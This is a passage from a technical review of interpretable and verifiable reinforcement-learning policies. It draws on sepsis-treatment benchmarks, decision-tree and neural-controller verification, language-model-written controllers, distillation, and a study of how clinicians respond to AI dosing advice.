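To verify the network, the software gives it each state, records the dose it chooses and keeps only the transitions that can follow that dose. With no choices left, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. The chain has 717 states and 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the MDP. Its survival rate, computed exactly, is 0.8751, the best possible. Because the network had the optimal answers to copy, this score is weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning would do alone.

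In a finite model, any policy of this kind amounts to a table with one action per state. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network arrives at a dose, so a black box is at no disadvantage. An auditor can read the whole table with 717 queries, so the result that an auditor may need exponentially many is not a problem here.

The Markov chain can also be used to calculate the probabilities of more specific outcomes. About 22% of patients in the model survive without ever receiving either drug, 54% receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point, and 10% receive the maximum dose of both at some point.

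### A perfect score with a doubtful rule

Gross also measured which of the 47 inputs the network relied on. Cutting the connections from the fluid dose over the previous four hours lowered the recomputed survival rate more than cutting those from any other input. Gross then shuffled each input's values between states and counted how often the recommended dose changed. By this measure, the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the network mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a rule could fail wherever past doses and the patient's condition are less closely linked than in the model.

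This suspicion is much less certain than the survival rate. Lu and colleagues found that leaving past doses out of the state led to excessive treatment, so a good policy should use them to some extent. Gross, Betten and Spieker showed that networks with identical behaviour can rely on different inputs, so the ranking may be peculiar to this network. The network may also use the exact fluid value partly to identify the state, because it was only ever given one set of readings per state.

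The network could perform perfectly in the model under any of the three explanations. They matter for a real patient, whose readings will hardly ever match one of those sets exactly. The network will still recommend a dose for that patient, but the proof doesn't cover that dose. A doctor who could read the rule would see at once whether it reacts to falling blood pressure.

Any fault in the model also carries over to the proof. The transition probabilities come from treatment between 2001 and 2012, and individual probabilities can be off by several percentage points even though the survival rate computed from them is exact to four decimal places. If hidden confounding makes vasopressors look harmful in the model, the model checker will correctly prove that a harmful policy is optimal in that model. Gross repeats the benchmark developers' warning not to use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

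A finite model is only practical if it is small. Ten levels for each of the 47 inputs would give 10⁴⁷ possible states. According to Gross, when all the inputs are written out explicitly, the model file grows to several gigabytes and model checkers run out of memory before they can load it. Including only the states that patients can reach under the policy helps, but in this case patients could reach all 717 states. The software also can't handle policies that depend on the patient's history unless the history is part of the state, which adds states.

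### Single decisions in continuous systems

In engineering, positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so no program can check every state individually. It has to analyse whole ranges of inputs, which makes the form of the policy important.

Many neural networks are made of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Take a tiny network that computes

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

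for an input x between 0 and 2, and suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. A quick method computes a range for each unit. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. This doesn't rule out an output above 1.5, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x. Splitting the problem at x = 1 settles it. Below 1, the second term is 0 and the output is x. Above 1, the output is always 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1.

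An exact proof may need such a split for every unit whose input can be positive or negative. With 100 such units, there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, although a good tool can rule out many at once. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 result by Katz and others that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Many individual networks can still be easy to verify.

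A decision tree avoids this search because its tests divide the possible inputs into boxes, one for each endpoint. Paleja and colleagues give the example of a car that must never accelerate by more than 5 m/s² when a person is within five metres. A program goes through the tree once, works out each endpoint's box, and checks the acceleration wherever the box includes distances under five metres. This takes time proportional to the number of tests times the number of input variables.

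In some of their trees, each endpoint contains a linear formula instead of a fixed action. The check is barely harder, since a linear formula takes its highest value at a corner of the box. The program finds that corner by choosing the upper limit for inputs with positive coefficients and the lower limit for those with negative ones. In their driving tasks, the trees had 16 endpoints, while the largest networks had about 69,000 to 83,000 parameters.

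So the claim by Maes and colleagues holds up well for properties of a single decision. But the advantage comes from the boxes, and a policy can have boxes without being readable. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) extends a verification method for neural policies to policies that combine many trees, using a reasoning tool made for such ensembles. Each tree is simple, but a person can't work out the combined decision of a large ensemble by hand.

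### Following a tree through many steps

A controller can steer a system into a dangerous state even if each of its decisions looks reasonable. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) examines how to prove that a system controlled by a decision tree reaches its goal without entering such a state. One of its examples is a cart that has to keep a pole upright, for which the paper shows a tree with only two tests. Every 0.02 seconds, the controller decides which way to push the cart. It pushes left if the pole leans more than 0.014 radians to the left or is rotating to the left faster than 0.201 radians per second, and right otherwise.

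The next push is easy to work out, but it is hard to tell whether the pole will ever fall. A verification program starts with the set of all possible starting positions and divides it according to the tree's tests. It moves each piece forward one time step under the action for that piece, then repeats the process. If the tree has three endpoints, each piece can split into as many as three at every step, giving up to 59,049 pieces after ten steps. There are usually far fewer, because most pieces lie entirely on one side of a test.

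Schilling and colleagues prove that without a time limit, no algorithm can solve this problem for every tree, even when the system is extremely simple. With a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. In this theoretical sense, checking a readable tree over many steps is at least as hard as checking a single decision of a neural network.

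Trees have a disadvantage here because two almost identical states on either side of a test can lead to opposite actions, so nearby paths separate. As Schilling and colleagues point out, a neural controller with continuous outputs usually responds similarly to similar states, which makes it easier to track them as one set. *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses this kind of analysis to track ranges of states in continuous time. An annual competition also compares verification tools for neural controllers.

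A proof about a policy needs to account for continuous time because a system can break a limit between two decisions. Schilling and colleagues show a drone that is inside its safe corridor at every decision but briefly leaves it in between. A proof based on four-hour steps in sepsis care could likewise miss unsafe states between steps.

One way to verify many steps is to write all of them into a single logical formula. The 2023 paper *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* compares this with analyzing only a few steps at a time. The second approach is often more manageable, but it overestimates the set of possible states, and the errors build up. If this enlarged set stays safe, so does the real system, but an unsafe state in the set may be one that the real system never reaches.

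Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to copy a neural network. Their proof for the cart-and-pole problem used some approximations. For a simplified version of the video game Pong, they found an invariant set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. Such a set proves that a system that starts inside it stays safe for unlimited time, and they suggested looking for one in the cart-and-pole problem too.

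Their cart proof covered ten steps. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tested whether such proofs extend to longer runs. They selected six policies, three of them VIPER trees, that had kept the pole up for an average of at least 490 out of 500 steps. All six could be proved safe for ten steps, but none for 200, and one for only 27. The researchers found actual failures before step 200 in two of the trees. The other four policies may be safe, since the method can raise false alarms or run out of memory.

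One of the two failing trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions. A test with 1,000 random starts would have about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure. The reward was not at fault, because it counted exactly the steps for which the pole and cart stayed within their limits. The failures were too rare to noticeably change the average reward.

Guarantees from simulation have the same weakness. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) presents a method that finds the best small decision tree for a system that can only be simulated, skipping trees that cannot be better. The resulting tree is provably the best for the chosen starting states and a fixed list of possible tests, but the proof doesn't extend to other starting states.

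König and colleagues also use failed proofs to improve a tree. They trace each failure back several steps and start half of the additional training episodes from the states that led to it. In a task where a car must swing its way out of a valley, none of the 12 original trees could be proved to succeed from every start. After the additional training, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start, compared with 46 of 60 when the additional training used only ordinary starts. For the cart and pole, the average number of steps covered by a proof rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No proof reached 200 steps, and 40 of 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory.

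The cart and pole is a standard exercise with four measurements, a known equation of motion and no randomness. A septic patient in the ICU-Sepsis data has 47 measurements, and nobody knows the equations for how the patient's condition changes. Each decision in a small treatment tree would be easy to check, but proving what happens to patients over several days would be much harder, even with a correct model.

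### Controllers written by language models

Researchers can have a language model write a policy as a computer program instead of training one. They then test the program in a simulator and ask the model for improvements. Bosio and Mueller (2024) did this in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* for a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. The best program has two rules. Far from the top, it pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already moving. Within 0.5 radians of the top, it pushes back in proportion to the angle and the speed.

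Bosio and Mueller describe such programs as "easily verifiable", but reading one correctly takes care. This program pushes against the lean only because it reverses the sign of one sensor reading when it calculates the angle. A reader could easily miss that minus sign, and without it the program would push a leaning pendulum further over.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to hot steel rolling, where a mill thins a slab in several passes. For each pass, the program sets the reduction in thickness, the waiting time and the rolling speed. The researchers say that an expert can inspect and change each rule, but that "manual inspection does not scale", because a single search produces dozens of programs, each with a practically unlimited number of possible inputs.

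They therefore built an automated audit that first checks the code for forbidden operations and calculates the possible range of each output. For some properties, it then translates the program into equations and uses Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints, to search for an input that would violate the property. If no such input exists, the property is proved. The audit tests the remaining properties on 207 inputs and takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

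Z3 proved that none of the 174 programs ever requests a negative reduction, exceeds the mill's limit on reductions or makes the slab thinner than the target. Yet the best program failed to finish 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one of them, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm but got stuck at 5.400015 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm exceeded the 3.4 mm allowed in one pass, so the rule for the last pass didn't apply. Another rule set a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulator treats as no reduction at all, and the program repeated this request until time ran out.

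None of the audit's 11 properties required the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues note that one more line would have caught the fault by requiring the program to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is allowed. The argument from an arbitrary formulation runs into this difficulty when nobody has thought of the right property. The rules were readable, and a careful reader might have spotted the gap between them, but the researchers found it by running the program on new jobs.

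The audit software also had faults. At first, when it couldn't translate an instruction that changed a variable, it kept the variable's old value. This produced invalid proofs for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab always gets at least as large a reduction. With a 5 mm target, the best program actually requests a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. Another check passed all 174 programs because it compared a formula with itself. After correction, it could prove the property for only 98. Siboni and colleagues conclude that verification tools also need to be tested.

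The three safety proofs also cover only what the program requests, not how the mill responds. On 81 test jobs, the best program exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple program written by hand.

### Shields

The steel programs passed the three safety checks partly because they choose from a list of permitted reductions. The simulator also enforces this list before every pass. No reduction on the list is negative, above the mill's limit or large enough to overshoot the target. A neural network that had to choose from the same list would therefore satisfy the same three properties, even if no one understood how it worked.

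Such a safeguard, called a shield, replaces the policy's action only if that action would break a rule. The shield that Gross used in training was unusually strict because it allowed only optimal doses. A hospital could use a much simpler shield that blocks the highest vasopressor dose when blood pressure is normal, and this shield would be interpretable even if the policy were not.

König and colleagues object that shielding moves the verification problem to the shield, which must itself be provably safe and stay in place while the policy is in use. This is easy for a rule about a single dose. A shield against a danger several steps ahead needs a reliable model of the system to determine which actions still allow the danger to be avoided. A shield also won't make a poor policy useful. The list of permitted reductions did not prevent the steel program from stalling, because it always allowed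 the program to request too small a reduction.

Gross found that under every possible policy in the sepsis model, at least 18.65% of patients reach a state with both severe organ failure and low blood pressure. No shield could bring the share in the model below that minimum.

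## Benchmark comparisons: how much performance an interpretable policy gives up

A small decision tree is easier to check than a large neural network, but patients may do worse under it. The price of interpretability is the performance that users give up by insisting on an interpretable policy. If Π_int is the set of policies that count as interpretable, the price is

J(π*) − max J(π), over all policies π in Π_int

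Suppose a decision tree is too small to include the test that would separate two groups of patients, so both groups must get the same treatment. In group A, 90% survive with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 2. In group B, 40% survive with treatment 1 and 70% with treatment 2. If 90% of patients belong to group A, the tree should give everyone treatment 1, and 85% survive. With a policy that separated the groups, 88% would survive, three percentage points more. The whole loss falls on group B, whose survival rate drops from 70% to 40%.

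If only 60% of patients belong to group A, treatment 2 becomes the better choice for everyone, and the loss rises to six points. So the best tree for one hospital may be wrong for another with a different mix of patients. In an ordinary MDP, the best action in one state doesn't depend on how many patients are in the others. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) stresses how much optimal trees differ from ordinary optimal policies. It develops guidelines for deciding which COVID-19 patients get a ventilator in a shortage. Its algorithm works much like a standard method for MDPs, but allows only trees at each step. The trees use only the patient's current state, because a search that included earlier states might be intractable.

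Researchers can search for an interpretable policy directly, or they can train a black-box policy first and then train a small policy to copy it, which is called distillation.

### Searching among short formulas

Maes and colleagues searched directly for formulas, running each search with and without one-step lookahead. Without lookahead, a formula could use only the current state and the action. With it, a formula could also use the reward and next state that a simulator predicts for each action.

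Their program first writes out every formula up to a chosen length. For choosing among HIV drug combinations with lookahead, there are 990,020 formulas of up to five symbols and 18,452,520 of up to six.

Many of these formulas describe the same policy. For example, if r is the predicted reward, then r and 2 × r rank the actions in the same order. The program compares the formulas on a sample of states and, when several choose the same action in every sampled state, keeps only one of the shortest. This leaves 82,944 candidates of up to five symbols and 798,004 of up to six. The program can occasionally discard a good policy, because it treats two policies that differ only outside the sample as the same.

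To find the best candidate, the program treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces many slot machines with unknown payouts and has a limited number of pulls. Here each candidate policy is a machine, and a pull is one simulated run under that policy. After trying every candidate once, the program always picks the one with the highest index:

A_n = r̄_n + 2/θ_n

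Here r̄_n is the candidate's average return so far, and θ_n is the number of times the program has tried it. A candidate with an average of 0.5 after one run has an index of 2.5, and one with an average of 0.9 after ten runs has an index of 1.1, so the program tries the first one again. The second term shrinks with every run, so the search gradually concentrates on candidates with the best averages. In the HIV problem, the budget allowed about 12 runs per candidate on average. The slowest search, for balancing a bicycle, took about 17 days.

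Maes and colleagues compared the results with published scores for fitted Q iteration, a black-box method. The table shows the best formula's improvement over random actions as a share of fitted Q iteration's improvement.

| Problem | Formula with lookahead | Formula without lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Moving left or right on a line | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a bicycle | 100% | 100% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 99% | 83% |
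| Treating HIV | 90% | 0.07% |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | 35% | 0.2% |

In two of the five problems, a formula of at most six symbols was about as good as the black box, even without a simulator. Maes and colleagues suggest that researchers may have underestimated how many complex control problems have simple, high-performing policies. They also report experiencing the "antagonism between optimality and interpretability", and the last two rows show how large this conflict can be.

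In the HIV problem, the black-box policy scored 4.16 billion and the best formula with lookahead scored 3.744 billion. Without lookahead, the best formula scored about 5.2 million, roughly 1/800 of the black box's score. That formula has five symbols and includes only one of the two drugs, so the policy chooses the other drug at random. Allowing a sixth symbol slightly lowered the score, even though the larger search included all the shorter formulas. One possible reason is that the program picked formulas by their average score over a range of starting states, whereas the final test used a single starting state.

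The comparison with fitted Q iteration was also unequal, because that method learned from a finite sample of transitions while the formula search could run the simulator as often as needed. Maes and colleagues warn that the black box would probably score slightly higher with more simulations, so the performance given up in the HIV problem may be more than 10%.

### When the policy needs the model at every decision

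The successful HIV formula, √E′ / ln(T₁′), needs the simulator at every decision. If the simulator overestimates how strongly one drug combination boosts the immune response E′, the formula will rank that combination too high, even if the formula itself looks sensible. A formula without lookahead uses the simulator only during the search, so doubts about the simulator count against the formula that performs well.

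Hein and colleagues measured how a controller can fail when it keeps using a learned model. They applied eight methods to the same 10,000 recorded transitions from a simulated cart and pole. For most of the methods, they trained a neural network to predict the cart's movements, then tested each controller on both this learned model and the original simulation. The table gives the penalties for five of the methods (lower is better).

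| Controller | Penalty on the learned model | Penalty on the original system |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that searches the model at every decision | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Neural-network policy | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Short equations | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Hand-tuned PID controller | 2.03 | 3.04 |

The planner was by far the best on the learned model but the worst of the five on the original system. Every 0.025 seconds, it searches for a sequence of pushes that looks good in the model. Some sequences look good only because the model is wrong, so this is another case of the optimiser's curse.

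One of the equations, with a penalty of 2.73 on the original system, sets the push to 6.98θ + 2θ̇ + ρ + 0.94ρ̇, where θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position, and the dots mark speeds. The equations did slightly better than the neural network, so interpretability did not reduce performance in this test. But the network also held up well on the original system, so most of the protection probably comes from fixing the policy in advance rather than from being able to read it.

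Hein and colleagues repeated the search for a real cart built with cheap, noisy sensors. They used about 17,000 transitions recorded while a person drove the cart with a game pad. The search had 50 possible inputs and returned an equation that uses five of them. This equation balanced the pole on the first attempt.

A sepsis policy may also need to limit the number of drugs it uses. In *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment*, Pettit, Petersen and colleagues simulated treatment with many candidate drugs that regulate the immune response. They point out that neural-network policies tend to use every drug at every step, with every observation affecting every dose. Hospitals could not easily give such a treatment even if they understood the policy, so the researchers search for formulas that use only a few drugs.

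### Copying a network with a tree

The simplest form of distillation is to run the network, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to these examples. This can fail because the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visited, where the tree has no examples of what to do.

An algorithm called DAgger corrects this. It first fits a tree to the network's own runs. It then lets the tree control the system, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and adds these records to the examples. It fits a new tree to all the examples and repeats the process with that tree. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that DAgger was more effective than simple copying on both classic control problems and simulated robots.

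VIPER, the method Bastani and colleagues used to produce trees they could verify, also weights each state by how much is at stake:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

V(s) is the value of state s under the network's policy, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and then following that policy. If the worst dose lowers the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in one state and by one point in another, a mistake in the first state counts 20 times as much. Training therefore places a small tree's few tests where a wrong dose would do the most harm.

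The second step of DAgger is difficult for sepsis because hospital records don't show which states patients would reach if treated according to the tree. Researchers can get the network's recommendation for any patient, but to estimate those states they need a simulator, which relies on doubtful assumptions.

In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles distilled sepsis treatment policies trained on MIMIC-III into shallow decision trees. Their first deep Q-network agreed with the clinicians on only 23.1% of decisions. Adding a training term that rewards the network for behaving like the clinicians raised agreement to 90.6% without lowering the policy's estimated value. The trees agreed with the networks they copied in at least 99.8% of cases.

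Small disagreements add up over a course of treatment. With a fidelity of 0.998 and 12 decisions per patient, the chance that the tree and the network agree every time is 0.998¹², or about 97.6%, if the disagreements are independent. About 2.4% of patients would get a different dose at least once. If the disagreements all fell on the same patients, only 0.2% would be affected, but at every step. Those patients could be the ones with a rare and dangerous condition, and the average fidelity would still be 0.998.

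When a policy agrees with clinicians more often, an off-policy estimate can draw on far more patients. By the same calculation, at 23.1% agreement per decision, almost no patient's treatment would match the policy for 12 steps, while at 90.6%, about 31% of patients' treatments would. But a policy that agrees with clinicians this often also has fewer opportunities to improve on their decisions.

A shallow tree can match a network this closely only if the network's policy was almost that simple, at least for the patients in the test. The network may have helped find the policy, but applying it doesn't require hundreds of thousands of parameters.

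### Rudin's argument and the reply

In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that if an explanation agreed with a black box in every case, it would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the black box. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, she argues, users can't fully trust either one. She also rejects the common belief that better predictions require more complex models. In her view, simple models often perform about as well when the data consist of meaningful variables.

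Lan and colleagues' trees fit her argument well. If a tree sets the patients' doses, the tree is the policy, so its disagreements with the network no longer matter in themselves. If the network sets the doses and the tree only explains them, about two explanations in every thousand are for a dose the network didn't set. An automatic comparison of the two doses could flag those cases, but it would miss cases where the tree and network arrive at the same dose for different reasons, and Gross, Betten and Spieker showed that networks with identical behaviour can rely on different inputs.

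Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Regimes for Treatment Recommendation*, learned rules for treating asthma patients that account for the cost of treatments and of gathering the information the rules need. They hold that decision makers have no reasonable chance of using such models unless the models are interpretable.

The usual reply is that some tasks need complex policies. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, accept that even in simple settings the best treatment rule is often a complex function of the patient's characteristics. Their rules give a drug to every patient who falls into at least one box, such as "age up to 60, weight up to 80 kg and mild symptoms". They prove that, with enough data and boxes, such rules can approximate practically any policy as closely as desired.

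But a rule with enough boxes may be too long to read. Suppose two measurements are scaled from 0 to 1, patients are spread evenly over all combinations, and the drug helps exactly when the two measurements add up to less than 1. Like a decision tree, boxes can only approximate this diagonal boundary, and it takes about 25 of them to treat 99% of patients correctly, although the original rule fits into half a line. The theorem shows only that a long enough list exists. Tschernutter and colleagues cap the number of boxes to keep the rule readable, but the cap also limits how well the rule can perform.

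In the simulations, the interpretable rules fell short of the best possible rule by about as much as black-box methods did. But these rules choose between two treatments only once, so the result doesn't cover losses that build up over a course of treatment.

### Hypertension treatment and option exercise

Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Policies in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, calculated how much performance interpretable policies give up in blood-pressure treatment. They studied monotone policies, which never de-escalate a patient's treatment, and a variant called class-ordered monotone policies. Across 66.5 million patients, the best of these policies saved over 3,246 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 patients compared with clinical guidelines. A quality-adjusted life year is equivalent to a year in perfect health, so the gain is about 12 healthy days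 per patient. Garcia and colleagues describe the performance loss, which they call the price of interpretability, as low. The published version, *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, describes the policies as near optimal.

A monotone policy can be a table with thousands of rows, in which case a doctor would find its recommendations sensible but couldn't work them out by hand. The small loss in performance therefore comes mainly from requiring the policy to agree with clinical intuition. Garcia and colleagues did, however, vary the definition of interpretability and report that the policies were robust to this.

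*Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* notes that the calculation also assumes an exact model of how patients' health develops. It adds that under certain conditions an optimal treatment plan is already interpretable, so requiring interpretability would cause no performance loss, but that real clinical problems often violate these conditions to some degree. If the model is wrong, the true loss could be larger than calculated, or the interpretable plan could even outperform the one calculated to be optimal.

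In finance, researchers have tested tree policies on deciding when to exercise options. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and many options let the holder do this at any time before a deadline. Exercising early secures today's payoff but gives up the chance of a better one. The standard methods estimate the value of waiting and exercise the option when the immediate payoff is higher.

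Ciocan and Mišić (2018), in *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, used a decision tree that leads directly to "stop" or "continue". They simulated many possible price paths and looked for the tree with the highest average payoff. The best tree is too hard to compute in general, so they built theirs from the top down, choosing each test for its immediate improvement to the payoff. The resulting simple trees outperformed leading black-box methods on artificial examples and real S&P 500 data.

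By the definition at the start, an interpretable policy can never outperform the best unrestricted one. Ciocan and Mišić's trees outperformed the methods they were compared with, which was possible because those methods, though used in practice, are not optimal. They estimate a value at every point, and a small error in the value can turn "continue" into "stop", whereas the tree algorithm searches directly for good decisions. For an investor or a hospital, a comparison with available alternatives is more useful than one with the best possible policy, but its result can change whenever somebody improves the black box.

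### Measuring simulatability by computer

To compare how much performance interpretable policies give up across many tasks, researchers need an easy way to measure interpretability. Kohler and colleagues based two automated measures on Lipton's idea of simulatability. They used the time a computer needs to calculate one action to estimate the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it.

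Efficient library functions may let a computer run a large network quickly, which would make the network look simple. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that spells out each operation in order. Before this step, policies of the same type got almost the same interpretability score even when their parameter counts differed greatly.

One study distilled networks for 16 tasks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and tiny neural networks. Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by calculation time, but networks could be more interpretable when measured by size, because a tree's size includes every branch and not just the path for one decision. The measures are consistent with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Neither measure accounts for whether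 a reader knows what the variables mean.

On classic control problems, the small policies almost always matched the original networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they performed worse on average. No type of policy offered the best compromise between performance and interpretability on every task. A small neural network was best for landing a spacecraft in the game LunarLander, and a tree was best for Pong. Only fairly simple policies won at Pong, and Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can protect against overfitting.

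Of the tasks' characteristics, the number of inputs best predicted how interpretable a good policy could be. In a statistical analysis, it accounted for 81% of the characteristics' total importance for a policy's calculation time and 36% for its size. The sepsis benchmark has 47 inputs, though, and none of the 16 tasks had between 25 and 179. Many of a patient's measurements may also matter little for the dose, in which case the number of inputs would overstate how hard it is to find a good interpretable policy.

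### Where small policies still fail

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 endpoints. The table shows four of the results as average rewards.

| Task | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |
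| Walker2d, a walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In LunarLander, the tree scored higher than its teacher network, possibly because the network had overfitted. In the two robot tasks, the trees lost about half the reward, and a tree with 1,024 endpoints is already far too large to read. These robots need finely graded forces at several joints, but an ordinary tree can only choose forces from a fixed list.

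Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their best method counts how often each part of a tree is used, removes the least used parts, and keeps the change if the average reward stays above a set minimum. For the cart and pole, this left a tree with six endpoints that performed as well as before. In a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, the original tree earned 90% of the network's reward, a pruned tree with 116 endpoints earned 52%, and one with 32 endpoints earned 78%. Rewards varied so much between runs that some of these differences may be due to chance.

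In medicine, this kind of pruning could be dangerous. Suppose a branch applies to 0.1% of patients, and half of them die without it. Removing the branch lowers average survival by only 0.05 percentage points, which almost any limit on average loss would allow. Ringer and Tokic know that rarely used parts can be crucial, and they record every change for people to inspect. A doctor who read that record could object to the removal, but would have to judge it by the branch's purpose rather than by the reward.

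Writing policies in a different form helps with the robots. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the states by diagonal boundaries, places a linear formula in each region, and merges neighbouring regions when one formula fits both. For a car that has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the original network. Across nine tasks, the method's rules generally kept more of the network's performance than ordinary trees did, and the difference was substantial on HalfCheetah.

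The results also show that policies that imitated the network more closely didn't always perform better, because small deviations can build up until the system follows a different course. In a task with two poles balanced one on top of the other, a slight error in the force was enough to cause failure.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models, rather than people, to judge how interpretable the rules were. The models rated the new rules as more interpretable than ordinary trees in seven of the nine tasks and were evenly split in the other two. That seems to conflict with the user studies in which people preferred trees to equations. The trees in this comparison were mostly much larger, which may explain the difference, but nobody has checked whether the language models' ratings match human judgement here.

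None of the small policies that Kohler and colleagues tested could master Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots enemies and surfaces for air. The game has 180 inputs and 18 actions. Small neural networks failed, and so did trees and formulas, so the difficulty lies in making the policy small, whatever its form. A better search might still find a small policy that works, but until then, a user who insists on a readable policy for a task like this has to accept one that can't master it.

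## Experiments with clinicians: whether seeing the reasons improves decisions

On some tasks, a readable policy performs worse than a black box. One argument for accepting that loss is that people will use what they can read, for example to reject a dangerous dose. Experiments with clinicians can test this if they measure four outcomes: how much clinicians say they trust the advice, how often they follow it, whether they catch it when it is wrong, and how good their final decisions are. These need to be measured separately because a doctor may call an explanation very useful and then order the dose she had already planned, or she may follow a well-explained recommendation that harms the patient.

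Following advice more often can improve decisions even if the doctor understands none of it. Let c be the share of cases in which the advice is right and h the share in which the doctor alone would be right. If an explanation persuades the doctor to switch to the advice in an extra share d of cases, regardless of whether the advice is good, the share of right decisions changes by

d(c − h)

If advice is right 90% of the time and a doctor is right 70% of the time, an explanation that persuades the doctor to follow the advice in another 10% of cases raises the doctor's accuracy by two percentage points. If the advice is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation lowers it by one point. An explanation that helped doctors tell good advice from bad could improve decisions in both situations. The arguments for interpretable policies depend on this benefit, and only an experiment that includes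 bad advice can detect it. In sepsis, nobody knows how often the advice or the doctor is right, so researchers mostly measure how far doctors follow the advice, not whether they were right to.

### Twenty-four clinicians and a copy of the AI Clinician

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from a newer version of the same database and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive-care clinicians, 15 of them senior physicians. Each participant made one decision for each of four real patients while thinking aloud. They saw no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five readings that had most influenced how the system classified the patient. For the fourth, a different chart ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed how often doctors had chosen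 each. The researchers picked moments when the policy disagreed with what doctors most often did. Participants chose only whether to raise, lower or keep the dose of each drug.

Participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it included the chart of readings than when it used words alone. But they agreed with the AI on both drugs about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. With 24 decisions per version, each percentage has a standard error of about ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so the effect of the chart can't be separated from that of practice.

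The advice may have influenced decisions in a less obvious way. The share of decisions that matched the choice most of the senior physicians had made unaided was 63% without the advice and 50% with it. But of the 36 assisted decisions that differed from the senior physicians' choice, only six fully matched the AI. The transcripts suggest this was because few participants accepted the advice as a whole. Seven ignored it, three either accepted or rejected all of it, two always accepted at least part of it, and the other twelve picked out the parts they liked. One of these twelve preferred to start with fluids and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond.

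This habit undermines the estimates of the policy's value, because they assume that doctors follow the policy for both drugs at every step. A doctor who gives the fluid now but delays the vasopressor is mixing the policy with her own practice, and nobody has estimated the value of that mixture.

The chart of readings also did not explain why patients in one of the 750 clusters should get a particular dose, which is what doctors were asking. It showed only why the patient belonged to that cluster. One participant could not see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement, should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and went against the recommendation. An interpretable policy would at least have shown which dose followed from which reading, although it might not have shown why.

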